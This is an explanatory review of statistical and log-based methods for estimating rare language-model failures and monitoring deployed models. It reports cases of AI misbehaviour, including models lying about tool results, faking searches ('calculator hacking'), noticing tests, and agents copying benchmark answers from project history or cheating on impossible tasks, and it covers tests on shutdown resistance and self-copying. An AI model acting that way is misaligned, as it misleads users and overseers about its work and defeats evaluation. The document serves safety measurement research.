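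Two methods can estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs with far fewer samples than direct observation needs. Extrapolation measures how close a system comes to failing in a small test, then extends the trend to heavier use. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which the failure is common, then reweights the draws to estimate its probability under the original distribution. Both methods save samples by making assumptions about cases nobody has observed.

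Why a behaviour is rare also matters. In one service, a single prompt in a million might always produce a bad answer, while in another, every prompt might produce a bad answer once in a million tries. Ordinary users would see the same failure rate in both. An attacker who found the bad prompt in the first service would succeed every time, but in the second would need about a million attempts with any prompt. Some experiments therefore draw prompts at random, while others fix one prompt and draw many answers.

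### Forecasting from near misses

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour when the software samples the model's answer. A single harmless answer reveals little, but two queries that both got harmless answers may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. With natural logarithms throughout, their method has five steps:

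1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, let S be the fraction of test queries that score at least as high. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score has S = 1/1,000 and the tenth highest has S = 10/1,000.
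4. Fit a straight line, log S = aQ + b, where Q is the score. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n should reach by setting S = 1/n, then convert it back into a probability.

The last step gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, and the line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, the formula gives Q = −1.41 and p = 1.7%. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of p by two thirds, from −6 for 100 queries to −4 for 1,000, −2.67 for 10,000 and −1.78 for 100,000. No test query had an elicitation probability above 10^-4, but the forecast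 is that 100,000 queries will include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

The third line of the derivation as printed in the paper, Q = −(log n − b)/a, seems to have the wrong sign for b. In the example, that version would give a probability above 99% and wouldn't reproduce the two points that determined the line. The experiments presumably used the correct version, since their forecasts would otherwise have been far off.

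The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the tail probability falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify expecting this family here only by an informal analogy with the way a language model's loss falls during training, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

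### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because a model can compute that without sampling any answers. They used small sets of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

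Errors in the table are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Misuse forecasts | Straight-line fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in the share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error in the chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

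When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within one order of magnitude of the truth in 86% of misuse forecasts and 72% of forecasts across all settings. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is more useful for warning that a problem is likely than for measuring its size. Its errors tend to be on the cautious side, whereas the baseline usually underestimated the danger.

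The chance of at least one bad answer can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 10^-5 probability of eliciting a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. A developer who looked only for queries that reliably cause failures would miss this risk.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a narrow measure, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that no query would be worse than the worst one in the test gave an error of about a factor of three. But the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, and sampling a few hundred answers per query can't measure very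 small probabilities.

The researchers also tested 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, on multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined each prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it has real tools.

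Another experiment used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, one cheap and one expensive. Following the forecasts gave the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because the line depends on very few points. In the example above, the line predicts that one query in about 2.4 billion has an elicitation probability of at least 50%. If the highest value in the test had been one in 3,200 instead of one in 10,000, the prediction would have been one query in 36 million. Fitting ten points makes the line steadier, but the published tests extend the forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude.

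### How importance sampling works

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) the probability that a different sampler does. If y₁, …, yₙ are draws from q, the estimated probability of failure is

(1/n) × the sum of p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) over the draws that fail.

The ratio p/q corrects for how much more often the sampler q produces each output than p does. On average, the estimate equals the true probability if q can produce every failure that p can.

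For example, suppose the model fails once in a million answers and the sampler fails half the time. If the sampler raises the probability of every failure by the same factor, each failure has a weight of 10^-6/0.5, or 2 × 10^-6. Among 1,000 draws, about 500 fail, and the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10^-6/1,000 = 10^-6. The relative error is about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion answers to reach the same relative error.

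Now suppose the model also has a second kind of failure, nine times as common as the first, which the sampler never produces. The true failure rate is then 10^-5, but the estimate stays at 10^-6 with an apparent error of 3%. More draws would shrink the apparent error, but nothing in the sample would reveal that the estimate is ten times too low.

Giving the sampler a tiny chance of producing the second kind satisfies the mathematical condition but hardly helps in practice. If that chance is one in 100,000, about 99 of every 100 experiments with 1,000 draws produce no such case and give an estimate of 10^-6. The other experiment produces one case with a weight of 0.9 and gives an estimate of about 9 × 10^-4, which is 90 times too high. These estimates average to the right answer, but a developer who runs one experiment will almost certainly get the low estimate.

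### Searching for rare prompts

The use of these methods on language models goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studied three small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. The task was to estimate the probability that a model's highest-scoring next token, which it always output, would be a particular target token.

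The targets had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Wu and Hilton obtained reference values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, while each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. The reference values are rough for the rarest targets, because a token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives an error of around 50%.

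The two importance samplers favour input tokens that raise the model's score for the target. One adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find cases where the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as when it appears only if the last two input tokens match. If either sampler finds no input that triggers the target, its estimate is zero.

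Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target, so it does not need to find a trigger. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the vector from which the model computes its output scores on each run. It splits each vector into a part along a direction that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns n real vectors into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the fraction of these that would make the model choose the target.

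This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the split ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the pair of values is equally likely to be (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) or (0, −3). The values are uncorrelated and never both 3, but recombining them makes both 3 in one case out of 16. If the target requires a total of 6, the method estimates its probability at about 6% when the true probability is zero.

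Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat plain sampling and that importance sampling tended to do better. However, the loss they used to judge the methods is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer would not have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. For the rarest targets, the importance samplers often found no trigger and returned zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets.

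They also found that the choice of loss can reverse the ranking of methods. The loss that Wu and Hilton used gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one ten times too high, so it favours methods that habitually overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, their own method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better. They sensibly recommend choosing a method by how harmful each kind of error would be. Someone looking for catastrophic failures may accept overestimates, but these would waste the time of someone ranking many minor faults.

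### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of artificial activation vectors and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target. It discards the vectors that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. Multiplying the fractions of vectors that reach each new threshold gives the probability of the event.

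For example, if six stages each keep one vector in ten, the final probability is one in a million. With independent draws at every stage, a relative error of 10% would require about 5,400 vectors per stage, or about 32,000 in total, compared with 10^8 for plain sampling. The copies are not independent, so the actual number needed is higher.

The estimate is based on a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the model's activity, which may differ from the real one in the tails. They chose a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. Bell curves gave about five times as much error in comparable tuning runs. Even so, the method badly underestimated some targets, especially with hexadecimal inputs. They traced these errors to the fitted distribution, so running the search for longer would not have corrected them.

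Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same principle without access to a model's internal activity. Their software uses a separate model's embeddings to turn a list of random numbers into a string of tokens, which it sends to the model under test. It scores the answer by length or repetitiveness, then moves in stages towards prompts that produce more extreme answers. The model always gives its most likely answer, so the only randomness comes from the prompts.

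They tested ten models with public weights on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on excessive length. Every model showed severe behaviour, and the estimated probability of that behaviour varied a lot with the model and the way of generating prompts. Some estimates used as few as 200 evaluations, which can give only a rough figure. For example, an estimate from two stages of 100 independent samples, each keeping one in ten, would have an error of about 40%.

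These probabilities can be used to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues state that the figures do not estimate how often real users meet the behaviour. The method also depends on the fault coming in degrees. Answer length works well because a prompt that produces 2,000 tokens may be a step towards one that produces 20,000. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, no intermediate level leads towards that phrase, and the method can miss it, as an importance sampler can.

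### Rare answers to an ordinary prompt

A model can also give very different answers to the same prompt when sampled repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without wording designed to get around the training. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

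These counts depend heavily on the program that judged the answers. A judge with a false-positive rate of only 0.01% would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers for about 63% of requests. The much lower result for Olmo suggests that the judge's false-positive rate was below 0.01% on that model's answers, but it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors carry over into their estimates.

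Researchers estimated the probability of harm for each request by drawing answers from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then reweighting them to correct for the alteration. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 10^-4, although 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of answers needed most where the fault was rarest.

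The comparison offers little support for much smaller estimates. Its reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which contain only one harmful answer on average if the probability is 10^-4. The researchers also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers. Some of their reported probabilities are as low as 5 × 10^-12, and no independent measurement confirms them.

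Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10^-12 with the original wording to 1.5 × 10^-3 with the rewrite most likely to produce a harmful answer. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how likely harmful answers are when many users ask for the same thing in their own words.

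Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for some rewrites to predict the results for others. If a fraction F of test queries have an elicitation probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With F = 98% and n = 100, the chance is 87%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split probably put rewrites of the same request in both groups, so the test is better evidence about new wordings than about new subjects. The formula also gives zero if no test query exceeds the threshold, and forecasting then requires fitting the distribution's tail, as Jones and colleagues do.

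### How good the samplers are

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the outputs of such samplers resemble the failures they are meant to represent. The researchers sampled 50 million short answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 user prompts, a billion in all. They searched these for behaviours that a simple text pattern can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. This gave 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from 10^-5 to 10^-1, and many genuine examples to compare with the samplers' outputs.

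A sampler had to produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how well it covered the genuine examples and how realistic its own examples were. They compared several published training methods with a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by plain sampling and fine-tunes the model on them. At larger budgets, no published method was clearly better than the baseline with the same budget. Only one produced slightly more realistic examples, at its largest budget, and the difference was within the margin of error.

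Methods that do not train the model, such as writing special instructions for it, improved little after about 100,000 runs. The baseline needed about a million runs to match them. The kind of sampler that Angell and colleagues use met the 10% requirement on 12 tasks but never on the other nine, so its success on harmful requests may not carry over to other behaviours.

The benchmark also shows how poor coverage leads to underestimates. If D is the divergence that measures coverage and h is the fraction of the sampler's outputs that show the behaviour, an accurate estimate needs about

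e^D / h draws.

When a sampler needed fewer than the 960 draws available, its estimate was typically only 7% too low. Samplers that needed more draws mostly underestimated the probability, and the error grew with the number of draws they needed. Most samplers that met the 10% requirement were in this second group.

The best method at its largest budget was off by a factor of about four on average, after nearly four million runs of the model. Plain sampling would have done much better with the same compute. Three million plain samples contain about 30 instances of a behaviour with a probability of 10^-5, enough to estimate that probability to within about 20%. Importance sampling saves work only if the sampler takes little compute to build, serves many queries, or targets failures too rare for plain sampling to find. Angell and colleagues could use one sampler for all their requests, which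 spreads the compute needed to build it. A sampler can also be useful just for collecting examples of a failure to study.

Longer outputs make the problem harder because the divergence adds up over tokens. If a sampler's divergence from the genuine failures is 0.1 per token, then over 50 tokens D is 5 and e^D is about 150. Over 500 tokens, D is 50 and e^D is about 5 × 10^21. Xun and colleagues also tested two faults that were more complicated than those in their main tasks, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these faults, although they were not especially rare. None of these experiments included agent trajectories, which are usually far longer.

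### What the estimates refer to and how they go out of date

Each of these experiments estimates a probability under a distribution that the researchers chose, so none measures how often a failure occurs in a live service.

| Study | What varies at random | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries or system prompts written by a model, and in most tests the answers | The way of generating queries |
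| Wu and Hilton | Strings of independently drawn tokens | The model's top-scoring next token for each string |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same strings, represented by fitted activations in their own method | The model's top-scoring next token for each string |
| Angell and colleagues | The answers | One query at a time |
| Xun and colleagues | The answers | One prompt at a time |
| Eshra and colleagues | Token strings made from random numbers | The model's most likely answer to each string |

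A failure rate averaged over many prompts can change when users ask different things, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 1% of a service's queries are about drug doses, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those and on nothing else. The overall failure rate is 10^-5. If dose questions grow to 10% of queries, it rises to 10^-4. A developer who had estimated the rate separately for dose questions could recalculate the total from their new share. A developer who had used importance sampling over prompts could make a similar correction by reweighting the samples with the new prompt probabilities, if those are known and the sampler still covers the prompts that matter.

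An estimate for one fixed query does not change with the mix of users, but it becomes less relevant if people start to word the request differently. A new version of the model makes all the estimates out of date. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, gives a more realistic distribution, but plain sampling from it still yields too few of the rarest failures.

Attackers cause a worse shift because they reuse whatever works. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 may hardly affect the average over a million different queries, but someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt to the model. The researchers suggest repeating the forecasts on live queries so that the fitted line follows changes in use. This could reveal a gradual rise in risk, but a new attack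 would affect the line only after someone had used it.

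## Studies of recorded conversations and agent logs

The rare-event experiments estimate probabilities for prompts that researchers chose or generated. A log of past use contains the prompts that people sent, so a developer can use it to study the small part of the output space that occurs in practice. If one request in 5,000 is about Portuguese tax law, a random sample of 100,000 requests will contain about 20 such requests, even if no tester thought of the subject.

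A log includes only what users have already tried, and it has no labels showing which outputs were bad. Without these labels, researchers either name faults in advance and count them, or sort the log into patterns and have a person judge which patterns are a problem.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation counts named faults, although it also searches for new ones. It has four steps:

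1. Replay recent conversations, each cut off after a randomly drawn user message, with the new model writing the next reply. The part before the reply is called the prefix.
2. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named, and add any important ones to the list.
3. Freeze a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, which is a prompt that tells another model how to recognise it. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
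4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

About 700,000 of the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories tracked, 11 are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and 9 concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned, or awareness of being tested.

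The same graders produce the forecast and the later measurement, so a close match shows that the replay was realistic but doesn't show that the graders were right. Suppose a grader catches every case of a fault but also flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000. If the true rate doubles from 4 to 8 per 100,000, the measured rate rises from 14 to 18. Even if the forecast matched the measured rate perfectly, the developer would think the fault's rate had risen by less than a third.

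Replayed conversations are hard to recognise as tests. When asked to tell real use from tests, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from conventional test suites.

### How good the forecasts were

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were excellent and others were badly wrong. All rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

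| Behaviour | Measured with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast implied that this would become about six times rarer, but it became three times more common.

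The main positive result is that, among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases across all categories. In the harmful-content categories that OpenAI also tests with "challenging prompts" (real prompts that made earlier models misbehave), the replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

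Those two percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the replay predicted 12 correctly and the challenging prompts seven. Three of the 13 concern extremist content. The challenging prompts produced no extremist answers from any model, so they predicted no change, which the study counted as wrong in all three cases. Without these cases, the replay was right in nine out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven out of ten. The replay's correct forecasts on extremism are also weak evidence, because the forecast rates of about one per 100,000 correspond to a few replies at most.

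A developer also can't tell before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, but she can see which forecasts differ from the last measured rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by at least a factor of 1.5, and five of those eight rates moved in the forecast direction.

The replay did not beat the simple forecast that every rate will stay the same. The registered test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, which gives common faults the most weight. The replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, where a small p would have been evidence in its favour). Its large error in forecasting fabricated facts almost exactly offset its large success in forecasting lies about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories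 where rates changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed little.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some faults are always much more common than others. The correlations calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 are about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

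OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. According to the paper itself, the team first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After release, the team made the replay more realistic and used the improved version to register its final forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

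In the comparison with challenging prompts, the original forecasts gave p = 0.13, which is weak evidence that the replay was better. The April forecasts gave p = 0.006. Williams and colleagues then found mistakes in the figures for both rival methods, and correcting them raised the April value to 0.047. They state that the corrected result should not count as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

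A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model write different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, which they could do only after release. This gives

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on own prefixes) × (replay on own prefixes / real rate).

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old prefixes, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic replay. For example, suppose the forecast is 20, the replay on the model's own prefixes gives 10, and the real rate is 40. The old prefixes doubled the estimate and the unrealistic replay divided it by four, so the forecast is half the real rate. Because the two errors can partly cancel, a good forecast may be partly luck.

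The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this. The paper doesn't include a new ChatGPT forecast to show how much the fix helps.

Old prefixes had only a small effect, which is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products. If a new model can control a user's computer, people will ask it for things that no old conversation contains. People's use of a model also changes between releases. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model arrived, although changes to the service's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers suggest taking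 prefixes from the most recent weeks.

### Faults that a replay misses

OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one example on average and none 37% of the time. The researchers suggest that importance sampling might extend the range, but it would only help with faults that old prefixes can trigger.

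The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A kind that occurred in one in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. (They chose 0.5% so that, with up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing any would be at most 5%.) The audit of real conversations found nothing new, so they concluded that no new kind was that common.

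This conclusion depends on the audit detecting everything that appears ten times. The only evidence for its sensitivity is a replay of GPT-5.1, in which the audit would have discovered calculator hacking before that model's release. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find faults that appear ten or 20 times.

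Besides business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, the study left out temporary chats, developers who connect to the model through their own software, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning misuse has good reason to use the model in one of these ways, so the measured rates could be too low for the people a monitor most needs to watch.

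Agents are harder to replay because their tools change files and contact other systems. Running a new model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI's own programmers, another model simulated each tool's output. A judge that saw one real and one simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had the original trajectory, a copy of the code, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

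The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might still spot differences. In a more relevant check, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own trajectories gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The trajectories came only from employees and only from cases where the full state of the code was available.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%.

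An outside auditor usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some of the graders rely on it. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to tell whether a fault's rate is roughly one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but could hardly use it to detect a 50% increase. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may also predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

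### Sorting conversations into groups

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without a description of what to look for, which a grader would need. A model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, in a sentence or two. An encoder turns each answer into an embedding. The embeddings are then grouped by k-means, which places k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title, and the software arranges the clusters into broader categories that an analyst can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

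Clusters can reveal misuse that is invisible in any one conversation. Clio found a large group of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also compared clusters with the flags from its existing safety filters, and found that the filters often flagged harmless combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

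People who checked 200 of Clio's summaries by hand judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some requests out. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't belong there.

To test Clio as a whole, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set covering 18 categories of harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%, perhaps partly because Claude was reluctant to write or describe such conversations.

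These tests show that Clio measures common topics well, but they give little evidence about rare ones. Each category held about 5% of the conversations, so it was thousands of times more common than a fault that occurs once in 100,000. K-means also assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a unique one is hidden among the conversations in the nearest cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

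Privacy rules raise the threshold further. For general research, Clio discards small clusters to protect the identities of the people in them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio can leak private information, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. In a run of a million conversations, that minimum would hide any pattern rarer than one in 20,000. Anthropic's safety staff turn this rule off for their own investigations.

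### What a summary leaves out

Summarising and clustering reduce dimensions far more than an encoder does. In Clio's cost estimate, the software summarises each 1,000-token conversation in 100 tokens and sorts 100,000 conversations into 1,000 clusters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible conversations of that length and 10^500 possible summaries. Two conversations with the same summary get the same embedding, so no later step can separate them.

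An example in Tamkin and colleagues' paper shows how summarising and clustering conversations loses detail. A user asked for a caption for a video called "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing". The summary describes the video as being about digital marketing, and the cluster is called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". The lost detail hardly matters here. But if the summary of a medical conversation records only that the user asked for a child's dose of ibuprofen, it will be the same whether the assistant gave the right dose or one ten times too high.

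The question an analyst gives the summarising model therefore determines which faults can appear in the summaries. Clio's main question is about the user's task, so it suits a search for misuse by people but not for misbehaviour by the assistant. An analyst could instead ask whether the assistant claimed to have done something it hadn't, but she would have to think of that fault first.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Google system that still summarises conversations but does not embed them. The paper calls the step from text to vectors and back "lossy". Instead, a model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. A second prompt turns the most common keywords into a list of topics, a third assigns each summary to a topic, and the software repeats this within each topic. This avoids the distortions of embedding distance and makes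 it easier to see why conversations were grouped together. But choosing topics from common keywords still favours common behaviour, and the private version deliberately removes rare keywords.

Some loss of detail in a summary is desirable, because much of the variation between texts is irrelevant to the fault being looked for. Two programming agents searching for a function in different projects are doing much the same thing, but their raw commands share few words. A good summary leaves out the project-specific names so that differences in behaviour are easier to see.

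### Comparing groups of agents

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses summaries this way to look for misbehaviour in agent logs. The software splits each trajectory into actions, and for each action a model describes in two short lines what the agent did and why. An encoder turns each description into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. The software then plots the embeddings in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours close together.

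The software spreads each action into a small bell-shaped mound on the map and adds up the mounds for each group of agents, which gives a density f for the group. For K groups, the score of group g at a point is

density of g − (sum of the other groups' densities) / (K − 1).

A high score means that group g does something in that part of the map more often than the other groups do. If one model reads a project's old versions in 17% of its actions, while the other models average 1%, that part of the map will stand out. If every model did this in 17% of its actions, the score would be about zero.

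This method exposed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent rewrites code that has been removed from a project. The project's history still contained the missing code. The map showed an unusual cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 read that history, and closer inspection showed that it was copying the answers. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the published scores are close to multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the benchmark has 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and the others solved two fewer each, and a drop of two could be partly due to chance.

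A model used as a judge may miss this trick unless it is told what to look for. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, SWE-bench, in which an agent had listed a project's history to find the correct repair. The model labelled the action "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers described the known trick. This is a single example, and listing a project's history often is routine.

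To measure how much the software reduces human review, Zhong and colleagues had it rank each group's actions. The software favours actions that have a high score and are far from those already chosen. The table shows how many actions a reviewer reads, on average, up to and including the first clear case of misbehaviour.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
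| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Variety only, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

ImpossibleBench consists of programming tasks that an agent can complete only by cheating. The full method cut the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Removing the summaries made the search about ten times longer on SWE-bench, which supports discarding names and details. Choosing actions only for variety was slower than choosing at random on all three benchmarks.

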